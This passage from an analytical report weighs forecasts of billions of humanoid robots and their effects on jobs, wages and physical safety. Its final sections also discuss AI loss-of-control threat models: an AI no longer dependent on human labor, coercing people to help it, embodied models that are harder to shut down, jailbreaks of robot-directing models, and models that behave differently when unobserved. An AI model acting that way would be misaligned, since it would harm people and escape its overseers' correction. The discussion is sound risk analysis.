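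Lee would give more weight to shipments and would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that Lee had been wrong. That makes sense if employers are buying them to do work. As long as most go to laboratories, shows and data centers, another doubling of shipments is weak evidence about 2050. Morgan Stanley's midyear increase in its 2026 forecast for China should also change the 2050 forecast only slightly. Chen (2026), in *China's robot rush*, links the increase to faster mass production at Xpeng, Unitree and other makers, not to new evidence that the robots save money.

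Shipment counts also have to come from the same source every year. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Switching to that count from Smart Analytics Global's would show growth of at least 57% even if sales had not changed.

Expected results should not move the estimate much either. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). A forecaster who already assumed that decline learns little when it happens, and should revise the estimate mainly if costs stall or fall much faster.

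The factors also overlap, so multiplying all of them together would count some evidence twice. Robots that rarely need help win repeat orders, and those orders raise shipments. If all three happen in one year, tripling the odds is more reasonable than multiplying them by 6.6. Disappointments change the odds more slowly. Five years in a row without large repeat orders would cut the odds to about 0.3 times their starting value, lowering the probability from 14% to between 4% and 5%. The three-part model gives almost the same probability if no broadly capable, affordable humanoid has appeared by about 2032.

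## What deployment in the billions would mean for workers

A billion humanoids could supply the working hours of about 1.5 billion full-time employees. That assumes each robot works 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, at half a person's speed, and that a full-time employee works about 1,900 hours a year:

1 billion × 16 × 350 × 0.5 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 1.5 billion

The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so this would be roughly 40% of the hours people now work. The result depends heavily on how fast and how long the robots work:

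| How each robot works | Hours of human work a year | Full-time workers' hours from a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours a day, full human speed | 5,600 | 2.9 billion |
| 16 hours a day, half speed | 2,800 | 1.5 billion |
| 4,000 hours a year, half speed | 2,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 16 hours a day, 30% speed | 1,680 | 0.9 billion |
| 4 hours a day at home, half speed | 730 | 0.4 billion |

Supervision would offset some of this. If one technician looked after every ten robots, a billion robots working 16 hours a day would need about 300 million technicians, almost twice the American workforce. But robots that need so much supervision are less likely to sell by the billion.

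The effect on workers also depends on where the robots are used. Bank of America's and Morgan Stanley's forecasts differ mostly over household robots, which would mainly do chores that families now do without pay. The forecasts therefore imply similar effects on paid work, though some household robots would compete with cleaners and caregivers.

Not every hour of robot work would replace an hour of human work, because some robots would do tasks that nobody does now because of the cost. Cheaper production could also create jobs elsewhere. Economists have tried to measure the net effect of industrial robots on jobs.

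### What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They had no local counts of robots, so they estimated each area's exposure by assigning each industry's increase in robots to areas according to how many people had worked in that industry beforehand. An area with many car plants therefore had high exposure. To separate the effect of robots from the effects of other events in American industry, they used the increase in robots in European factories.

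Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.39 percentage points compared with other areas, or about six jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.77%. Much of the job loss was at shops, builders and other local businesses whose customers had less to spend. Because the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods, they estimated smaller national losses of 0.2 percentage points in employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% in wages. The local estimates are fairly convincing because the areas exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, but the national estimates are less certain because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

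In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied much the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. They found no loss of total employment, even though the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by an average of about 4.6, compared with one in the American study. Each robot replaced roughly two manufacturing jobs, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), but service firms hired enough people to offset the loss. Many factory workers stayed with their employer and moved into better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover.

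Workers in Japan did better still. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) studied the years from 1978 to 2017 using the prices of robots for different tasks. The price of welding robots fell faster than that of assembly robots, for example, so carmakers gained more than electronics firms did. A 1% fall in the price raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%, because companies with lower costs sold more. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by 2.2%. Adachi and colleagues put the comparable American figure at a fall of 1.6%.

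Graetz and Michaels (2018) found in *Robots at work* that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to productivity growth across industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found no significant loss of total employment, but low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies partly disagree because they compare different things. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports that French and Spanish firms that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense. Counting jobs only at the adopters would show gains even if the industry as a whole was losing jobs.

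The same can happen between countries. The Japanese research institute RIETI points out that Japan adopted robots unusually early and made them at home, so its factories had a head start on foreign rivals. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* compares countries by their innovation systems, the institutions that help firms develop and use new technology. Countries with weak systems replace more workers with robots, while those with strong ones may even add working hours, partly because they export more. But if humanoids spread everywhere, countries could not all gain jobs this way, because the world as a whole has no one to export to.

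Labor institutions also seem to matter, since robots in Germany displaced workers mainly in areas with weak unions. Stable employment can hide a loss of opportunity, because German factories adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people, who started out in services instead. It is unclear whether this harmed them, since more of them also went to college.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) suggests that workers in jobs requiring the least education would be most exposed to better robots. It scores American occupations by how closely their work matches what robots can do. Jobs that require the least education average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and those that require the most average 1.22 below it. Low-paid jobs are also more exposed than high-paid ones, though the link with pay is weaker. A high score does not mean that a job will disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo object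 that such measures leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

### Why the estimates cannot be scaled up

A billion humanoids would be about 280 for every 1,000 workers in the world. The American estimate is a fall in employment of 0.2 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, so 280 robots would mean a 56-point fall. Only about 60% of American adults have jobs, so hardly anyone would still be working. The same method gives a 118% fall in wages, which is impossible. With the Japanese estimate, employment would rise about sevenfold, and there are not enough people for that.

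These results are absurd because they apply the estimates far outside the range of the data. The United States had 1.81 industrial robots per 1,000 workers in 2017, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. A billion humanoids would bring the worldwide number of robots per worker to about 150 times that US figure. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that jobs and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread. Their most extreme case was 5.25 additional robots per 1,000 workers, which they estimated would lower employment by one percentage point.

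The loss per robot could be smaller than in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industrial robot does the work of three people, about twice as much as a humanoid working at half speed. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015) also reports some evidence that each additional robot raises productivity less than the one before.

But industrial robots left other jobs for the workers they displaced. German service firms could hire people partly because a welding arm cannot clean an office or deliver a package. A humanoid that could do those jobs would compete with the same workers again, and they would have even fewer alternatives if AI already did much of the office work. This competition is a stronger reason than the number of robots to doubt that the German experience would repeat itself.

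### What happens to wages as machines do more

Past estimates are no guide at this scale, so economists use models that divide work into tasks. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also lowers costs, so customers can buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do.

The second effect depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour. A robot that does the same work for $25 an hour displaces the worker just as a $5 robot would, but it saves $5 an hour instead of $25. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than people can therefore be worse for workers than much cheaper ones, as long as there is other work for people to do.

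New kinds of work have also appeared in the past. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this will protect workers forever. They argue that new jobs mostly recombine old basic abilities, such as seeing, planning and moving. If machines have all of those abilities, they can do the new jobs too.

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers are scarce, and earn more than the machines that could replace them, only if

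K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, L is the number of workers, and K is the amount of machinery, measured so that one unit does as much of a task as one worker. When there is enough machinery, machines do all the tasks they can and people do the rest. When there is too little, some people still have to do tasks that machines can do, and this competition lowers everyone's wage to the cost of renting one unit of machinery.

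If machines can do 60% of tasks, workers stay scarce as long as there are more than 1.5 units of machinery per worker. At 90% it takes nine units, and at 99% it takes 99. At 100%, no amount is enough. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which raises Φ, and investment, which raises K. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
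| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly with output, which grows 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Reaches every task | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Full automation in 5 years | Reaches every task | Collapse after about three years |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

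With the paper's chosen starting values, full automation leaves wages almost two thirds below their starting level, while output grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because many hard tasks remain. If the burst of automation came from AI in offices, much of the remaining work would be physical, and capable humanoids could end the recovery early.

These results change when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as land or minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years, even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after 25. In a separate model where machines speed up research, wages can rise very quickly. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they did not model them together.

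Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. In this model, AI can do any job with enough computing power, which for physical work includes the energy to run machines. A worker then earns at most the cost of replacing them with AI. For a warehouse worker, this ceiling would be the robot's cost per human-equivalent hour, which ranged from about $15 to less than $1 in the earlier examples. Labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero as computing power grows. Yet workers as a group earn at least as much as before, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

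The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power and where human skill is the only scarce input. Korinek and Suh start with an economy full of machinery that makes workers more productive. In their model, full automation lowers wages to what people could produce without machinery, and Restrepo's argument rules out only a fall below that level. People working in a zone without AI would also need land, energy and equipment, and robot owners might outbid them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if such inputs are scarce, but expects AI to increase the supply of many of them.

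The models also differ on jobs that stay human. Restrepo expects people to keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality and live performance, but at wages that never exceed the cost of automating it. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society reserves for people whatever a machine costs, perhaps including judges and priests. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. Workers would therefore gain much more if society firmly refused to use robots in some jobs than if it mildly preferred people.

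### Robots still have to be built

A sudden advance in software would not lower wages overnight, because companies would have to build the robots first. Korinek and Suh analyze a similar case, in which many tasks become automatable at once but the equipment for them does not exist yet. Applied to humanoids, their result would unfold in three stages:

1. The first robots earn about as much as the workers they compete with, so their owners make large profits. Wages fall as more robots arrive.
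2. Once robots do all of the newly automated work, people have moved to other tasks. Additional robots now make those people's work more valuable, and wages rise again.
3. Eventually there are so many robots that they earn no more than any other investment.

A billion humanoids could fall within the first stage. If robots could do more than 40% of the world's work but supplied only 40% of the hours, people would still be doing some of the same jobs as robots, at falling wages. The second stage may never come if robots keep learning new jobs as fast as people move into them.

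### Would aging populations absorb the robots?

Some people expect aging to solve the problem, because many countries will have fewer workers and more retired people to look after. Some evidence supports this. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other rich countries adopted robots faster than the United States largely because their populations were aging faster. In two of those countries, Germany and Japan, robots did not reduce total employment. In an aging country, a robot may fill the job of someone who has retired.

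Population aging would not create enough work for a billion humanoid robots. If China and the rich countries lose 300 million workers by 2050, roughly a fifth of the people they now employ, replacing them would take only about a fifth of the hours a billion humanoids could supply. If robots also gave 200 million frail people two hours of help a day, the share would rise to about a quarter.

Care work is also difficult for robots, because lifting a frail person is far riskier than lifting a box and many patients want human company. According to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021), evidence on how robots affect services such as long-term care was still scant. Displaced workers may not be able to fill the jobs that robots leave unfilled. A 55-year-old machine operator, for example, would have to retrain before working as a nurse, even if hospitals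 were short of staff.

Population aging is a good argument for deploying the first 100 or 200 million humanoids, especially in China and Japan, but a weak one for deploying the rest, particularly in countries where the number of young workers is still growing.

### How speed changes the outcome

If people work for about 40 years, some 90 million of the world's 3.6 billion workers retire each year. Morgan Stanley's forecast requires an average of about 67 million more humanoids in use each year from the mid-2030s, and these would work as many hours as about 100 million people. In principle, retirements could offset almost all of that added labor without layoffs. But nearly all young people starting work would have to find jobs that robots could not do, as happened on a far smaller scale in Germany.

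If growth never slowed, reaching Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots by 2036 would mean adding about 650 million in the final year. Those robots would do as many hours of work as almost a billion people, more than ten times the number who retire in a year. This extreme case shows how much the effect on workers depends on when the robots arrive as well as how many there are.

The pace of automation also depends on whether hardware or software is the obstacle. In Restrepo's model, when computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other work. When the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can eliminate a whole kind of work at once. Humanoids could follow both patterns. A shortage of factories and gearboxes would limit the number of robots at first, but a software update could later enable hundreds of millions of existing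 robots to do a new job in the same week.

Governments could slow automation to protect wages. Korinek and Suh tested this in their 20-year scenario by having the government start slowing automation after about 14 years. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually grows to almost everything that full automation could have produced. This supports a temporary delay more than a permanent limit, though a government would have to act before anyone knew how far wages would fall.

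### Who would receive the income

If an hour of human work were worth $5, the billion robots in the first calculation would do about $14 trillion of work a year, roughly an eighth of what the world economy now produces. Competition would determine who received the gains. While robots were scarce, their makers and first owners could charge almost as much as a worker costs. Once many companies sold robots, prices would fall toward costs, and customers would gain through cheaper goods.

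Either way, income would shift from workers to owners of capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one additional robot per 1,000 workers lowers American wages by 0.42% and raises income from capital by 1.87%. People with savings or pension funds would share in that gain, but many workers have neither.

Giving everyone a robot would not make up for lost wages. A $10,000 humanoid that earned its owner 10% a year after all costs would bring in $1,000 a year, so replacing the $40,000 an American manual worker earns would take 40 robots. Even a billion humanoids would be only about one for every eight people.

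Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Governments could also share the returns from robots by taxing their owners or holding shares in the companies that make them. They would need the money, because many depend on taxing wages and would have more people to support. Some workers who lose their jobs to industrial robots already end up on disability benefits, according to a study by Di Giacomo and Lerch that *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* cites. Policies for sharing the returns would be easier to introduce while employers still need workers, because that need gives workers political leverage.

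### Poorer countries

Many countries have escaped poverty by using cheap labor to make clothes and other simple goods for export. A humanoid that costs $15 for each hour of human work it replaces can't undercut a worker who earns $1 an hour. But at Todd's eventual cost of about $0.79, a humanoid could do a full-time worker's hours for roughly $1,500 a year, close to what garment workers earn in some of the poorest exporting countries. Companies could then make clothes near their customers and save on shipping as well.

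Something similar may have begun with industrial robots. Dauth and colleagues mention a study by the economist Marius Faber, who extended their method and found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico. The effect could be smaller in countries that trade less with the United States, but garment exporters depend even more on low wages than Mexican car plants do.

Poor countries could buy robots too, which could help them build houses and clinics they cannot afford now. But loans usually cost more there, electricity is less reliable, and technicians are scarce. If *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* is right that robots replace more workers where innovation systems are weak, these countries would also lose more jobs for each robot they bought. They could not easily tax the profits either, since most of the owners would live in China, the United States or other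 richer countries.

Countries with copper, rare earths or open land for solar power would fare better. In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of a fixed resource receive a constant share of output, so their income grows with the economy even when wages do not. A crowded country with few minerals, whose main advantage today is cheap labor, would have much less to sell.

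## What deployment in the billions would mean for physical safety and control

Large numbers of humanoid robots could cause physical harm in four ways. Robots could injure people in ordinary accidents. A shared fault could make a whole fleet dangerous at once. People could use robots as weapons or as a private army. And AI systems that no longer needed human workers could become harder to control.

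Accidents grow roughly in line with the total number of robots, but the other risks depend on different numbers:

| Risk | What it grows with | Robots needed before it becomes serious |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Robots in use and the hours they spend near people | Any number, with perhaps thousands of deaths a year at a billion |
| Shared faults | Robots that run the same software | Tens of thousands, if they do essential work |
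| Misuse | Robots under one command, compared with a country's police and soldiers | 50,000 to 150,000 in a country of 50 million people |
| Loss of human control | Share of essential work that needs no people | About 20 million, if they can do every job |

These thresholds are rough, but all are far below a billion, so someone who sees only a 14% chance of a billion humanoids by 2050, as in the earlier example, still has reason to prepare.

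### Accidents

Deaths involving industrial robots are one possible guide to how many people humanoids might kill. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched an official census of fatal work injuries and found 41 such deaths in 26 years. American factories had about 37,000 robots in 1991 and 103,515 in 2003, according to a United Nations figure in the Mail & Guardian. By 2017 they had 262,058, according to JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, a table from Japan's robot association. If the number grew steadily in between, the total comes to about 3.3 million robot-years (one robot in use for one year):

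41 ÷ 3.3 million ≈ 12 deaths per million robots a year

At that rate, a billion robots would kill about 12,000 people a year. Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths. EHS Today reports that an earlier count by the same government institute found at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which would mean about 22,000 a year with a billion robots.

Cars are the other comparison. The National Safety Council counted 1.44 deaths per 10,000 registered American vehicles in 2024. At that rate, a billion machines would be involved in 144,000 deaths a year. But most of the people killed were riding in or on a vehicle, and people don't ride in humanoids. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, reports 8,553 deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the vehicles.

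| Comparison | Deaths per million machines a year | Deaths a year with a billion machines |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, Layne's count | 12 | 12,000 |
| Industrial robots, earlier count | 22 | 22,000 |
| Motor vehicles, pedestrians and others outside | 29 | 29,000 |
| Motor vehicles, everyone | 144 | 144,000 |

The true figure for humanoids could fall outside the range between the top and bottom rows. Most industrial robots work behind fences, and at least 24 of Layne's 41 deaths happened during maintenance, so the rate for robot arms partly depends on how often people enter areas they normally stay out of. A household humanoid would be near people all day, including children who have had no safety training. On the other hand, an industrial arm can be much stronger and faster than a humanoid.

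Cars are also a poor guide, because they run for far fewer hours than a working humanoid might. The average American vehicle travels about 11,000 miles a year, which takes roughly 370 hours at 30 miles per hour. A humanoid that works 4,000 hours a year could injure someone during about 11 times as many hours. If humanoids killed bystanders at the same hourly rate as cars, a billion of them would kill more than 300,000 people a year.

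But a moving humanoid has far less kinetic energy than a car. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the IEEE study group's report, gives the average model's weight as 66 kg (Prather and Keller, 2025). At walking speed, that model has about 75 joules, while a 1,500 kg car at 30 miles per hour has about 135,000. If deaths were proportional to kinetic energy, the 300,000 deaths would fall to fewer than 200. That estimate is probably too low, because a robot could also kill someone by dropping a patient, starting a fire or mishandling a knife.

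Death rates also change as a technology matures, so a figure from a mature technology may be too optimistic for a new one. In 1913, American vehicles killed 33 people per 10,000 registered, and the rate has since fallen by 96%. At the 1913 rate, a billion machines would kill 3.3 million people a year. Robot arms have become safer too. The number of deaths in each five-year period hardly changed while the number of robots grew about sevenfold. The rate fell from roughly 23 per million robots in 1992–1997 to 8 in 2013–2017.

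Robots also cause injuries that aren't fatal. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, recommends better guards, sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to prevent finger amputations. Humanoids have already hit bystanders. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that one accidentally kicked a child during a martial arts show in China, though the incident ended well.

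Makers cannot prove in advance that humanoids will rarely kill anyone. To show with 95% confidence that humanoids kill no more often than robot arms, makers would need about 250,000 of them to work for a year without a death, by the rule of three. Injuries and near misses are more frequent, so they can give earlier warning if makers report them.

Koetsier expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026). Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services, told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in collecting and learning from unexpected failures. iMerit gains if robot makers agree, but Cass is right that a polished demonstration does not show what a robot will do in a cluttered home with children and pets.

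### Why switching off a humanoid can be dangerous

When something goes wrong with a factory arm, a worker can press a button that cuts its power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the original problem. A 66 kg robot that topples releases around 500 joules, about seven times its kinetic energy at walking speed. Prather and Keller note that the robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person under it.

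Engineers call an immediate power cut a Category 0 stop. In a Category 1 stop, the motors keep power until the machine has come to rest. Agility Robotics uses a Category 1 stop so that its warehouse robot Digit can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company's newest robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling brings the robot's weight closer to the ground before anyone is near enough to be hit if it falls.

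A humanoid robot can make a controlled stop only if its battery, motors and balance software still work. If one of them caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls* describes backup airbags that could inflate after the robot loses its balance and before it hits the ground. The airbags might also soften the blow to a person, though that would need separate tests.

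Existing ISO safety standards each leave a gap for humanoid robots, according to the British standards body BSI. The one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in factories. ISO is now writing a standard for self-balancing robots. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that is helping to write the standard. It should therefore be ready in mid-2028, a few months after Koetsier expects the first humanoids to work outside safety cages.

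Even then, the standard will not cover most of the robots in some forecasts. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft in mid-2026, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, while Bank of America expects most humanoids to be in homes. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator fully controls, and many current humanoids need remote operators at least some of the time. A later second part will cover how companies should install these robots for particular jobs.

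China published its own humanoid standard in 2026, which requires emergency stops and limits on force so that an arm cannot crush a finger, according to Robotics & Automation News. If a robot loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation, it must go into a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. These responses are sensible for a robot standing still, but one in the middle of a step may have to keep moving to be safe, and one holding up a patient must not let go.

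Care work is hard to regulate for the same reason. Robots that work beside people normally have to avoid touching them and limit their force if contact happens. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to hold the person firmly, which Prather and Keller say exceeds what the current standard for such robots allows.

### One fault in a whole fleet

Ordinary accidents mostly happen independently of one another. If a billion robots caused an average of 12,000 deaths a year this way, the yearly total would usually stay within about 220 of that average, and hospitals, insurers and regulators could plan for it. But robots of the same model run the same software, so a single mistake can affect all of them on the same day.

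Suppose one maker has 200 million robots in use and sends them all an update overnight. If the update makes one robot in 10,000 injure someone before the maker withdraws it, 20,000 people are hurt. Trying the update on 1% of the robots first would have reduced that to 200. Updating in stages is one of the cheapest safeguards available, but it works less well for faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as a heat wave, because every robot may have the update by the time those conditions occur.

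The most important number for safety and control is the size of the largest group of robots running the same software. AgiBot and Unitree together made between half and three quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, depending on the count. Even if dozens of companies made robots, many might license the same AI model and share its mistakes.

A fault can also do harm by stopping robots. If 50,000 humanoids did most of the lifting and cleaning in a country's hospitals, an update that disabled them could cause deaths without any robot touching anyone. Employers could reduce this danger by buying from more than one maker and keeping enough trained people to take over.

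AI models can make mistakes that are hard to find in testing because the same action may be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The lab's researchers recommend giving AI models clearer written rules, along with other defenses.

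Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that still work when the AI model is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These layers protect against shared faults better than rules inside the model do, because a bad update to the model would leave them intact. But a brake for a walking robot has to lower it into a controlled crouch, so the brake needs its own sensors and software, which can also have faults.

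Attackers could exploit a security flaw shared by many robots. In 2025, security researchers disclosed that an attacker within wireless range could take control of several commercial legged robots, and that the attack could spread from one robot to others nearby. Such a flaw is mainly a nuisance when there are a few thousand robots in laboratories and shows, but with millions in homes, it could let a criminal or a foreign government watch people, damage property or hurt someone.

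The US government's July 2026 finding, which led to the restriction on foreign robots, was based partly on this concern. According to the FCC fact sheet, the government warned that attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots". The fact sheet does not describe a particular flaw or attack, so it supports the general argument more than any claim about a specific maker.

Country of origin is also a rough measure of security, since an American robot with a badly protected update system could be easier to hijack than a well-protected Japanese one. A defense bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would also bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

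*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards. That emphasis made sense when robots worked one at a time in laboratories, but it is poorly suited to large connected fleets.

### Armed robots and soldiers' consent

Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader with enough obedient robots would not need to worry about such refusals.

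Replacing a country's police would take surprisingly few robots. Many countries have about three police officers per 1,000 people, or 150,000 in a country of 50 million. If each robot worked two or three shifts a day, 50,000 to 75,000 could cover the same hours. By some forecasts, makers will ship about that many humanoids in 2026, so the main obstacle is what the robots can do. Today's models could not chase a suspect through a building or keep order in a crowd.

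Humanoids would help armed forces most in occupying a place and controlling the people in it. Armed forces can already kill people with drones, but drones cannot easily search an apartment, guard a door or make an arrest.

A robot force would still depend on people. If it needed one technician for every ten robots, 50,000 to 150,000 robots would need 5,000 to 15,000 technicians, who could refuse to cooperate. Their ability to refuse offers some protection, but a government can more easily select that many technicians for loyalty and watch them than it can an entire police force. The protection would also weaken as robots became more reliable or began to repair one another.

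Civilian robots are part of the danger too. Whoever controls the updates for a million household robots might be able to turn them against their owners, and those robots could then outnumber police and armies.

One possible safeguard is to train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier would, but a robot that refuses orders it judges to be wrong is harder to correct when its judgment is wrong. It might be safer to require several officials from separate institutions to approve any use of force, and to keep a record that courts can inspect. Software updates would need the same approval, since a leader who could change the software could remove the restriction.

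Robots could also shift power between countries. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and gain decisive military dominance. They suggest that having twice a rival's output could be worth a 30-year technological lead, and that authoritarian governments might have an edge in industrial growth even if they lost the race to build advanced AI.

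The 30-year figure may come from how long it takes an economy to double if it grows a little over 2% a year. More output does not automatically produce better weapons, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. Dominance on that scale would probably also require self-expanding industry, which has not started. Still, other governments may be unwilling to let their robot industries fall further behind China's.

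### AI's dependence on human labor

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. If everyone died, power plants would soon stop, and so would the AI systems. An AI system with the goal of staying in operation would therefore have a strong reason not to kill or disable the people it depends on. People could also stop a dangerous system by refusing to maintain it, much as soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders.

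A large robot workforce could remove one check on AI systems, their dependence on human labor. In a debate with Lee, Cotra argues that AI systems would probably have to do without human labor entirely before they could drive humanity extinct. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people.

If the number is 30 million, about 20 million humanoids could supply the same hours, assuming each works 16 hours a day at half human speed. On the path fitted to Morgan Stanley's forecast, the world would have that many in about 2036. The robots would also have to do every necessary job wherever it arises, including repairing other robots, which would be harder than supplying the hours.

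Lee doubts that robots will soon replace human workers entirely. A machine may do 99% of the work in a mine but still need a person on the spot for the last 1%, and the same is true of work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in many other places. Chip plants are especially difficult to automate because much of what their staff know is not in any manual. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart them if the staff disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on such knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by experiment.

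AI's dependence on human workers could stop being a check on it before robots can do every job. Cotra points out that if only a few thousand people were still essential, an AI system might find enough who would help willingly or under threat. Lee thinks robots will still need far more people than that. But Lee also thinks AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though people might not accept this.

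The main objection to this argument is that an AI system could do great harm without robots. It might attack power grids or banks through software, help someone make a biological weapon, or persuade and pay people to act for it. Dependence on human labor would not stop a system that misjudged the consequences or acted without regard for its own survival. Cotra also thinks a very capable AI could possibly do without humanoids by developing tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee thinks such technology could take decades.

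These replies are good reasons not to treat the number of robots as the main warning sign for AI risk, but robots still matter. An AI system that can disrupt a power grid still needs people to repair the grid, so people would keep some bargaining power after a software attack. They would lose much of it if robots could do the repairs.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that AI systems with access to their own hardware might remove safeguards, and that physical bodies could make an AI model harder to isolate, return to an earlier version or shut down. A company can stop a model in its own data center with one command, but a robot that runs its AI on board can keep moving after it loses its connection, unless its maker has designed it to stop.

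Tests can find some of these problems early. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania showed that disguised requests could get AI language models to direct three robots to do harmful things the models would normally refuse. That test concerned misuse by people, while a test for loss of control would have to check whether a robot lets people stop it before it finishes its task, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody seems to be watching. Simulations can make such tests safe, but a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in a real building.

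### What slower deployment would buy

Fast growth makes it hard to learn from experience. On Musk's path to a billion humanoids by 2036, the number in use would almost triple each year, so about 65% of them would be less than a year old. Makers would find slow-developing faults only after building most of the fleet. At the 58% average annual growth that Morgan Stanley's forecast requires, about 37% of the robots would be less than a year old.

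Slower growth would reduce accidents only if safety improved in the meantime. The death rate for American robot arms fell by about 5% a year over the period Layne studied. If humanoids became safer at that pace regardless of how many were in use, reaching a billion robots ten years later would mean about 40% fewer yearly deaths at that number. But if makers learn mostly from robots in use, they would learn little during a delay with few robots at work. Starting in workplaces with trained adults, and moving into homes only after a good record there, would probably reduce accidents more than slowing every use equally.

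A delay of even two or three years would help with shared faults by giving ISO time to finish its standard and governments time to require updates in stages, but the delay alone would not make insecure software safe. Regulators could instead limit how many robots a maker may update at once, which would slow the spread of faults without slowing sales.

Delay is less certain to protect against misuse. Parliaments need time to decide who may command armed robots, but a country that waits alone could give a rival the advantage. Limits on robot police and soldiers would work better if several countries agreed to them. Slowing the spread of household robots would do little to stop a government that needs only 100,000 armed robots.

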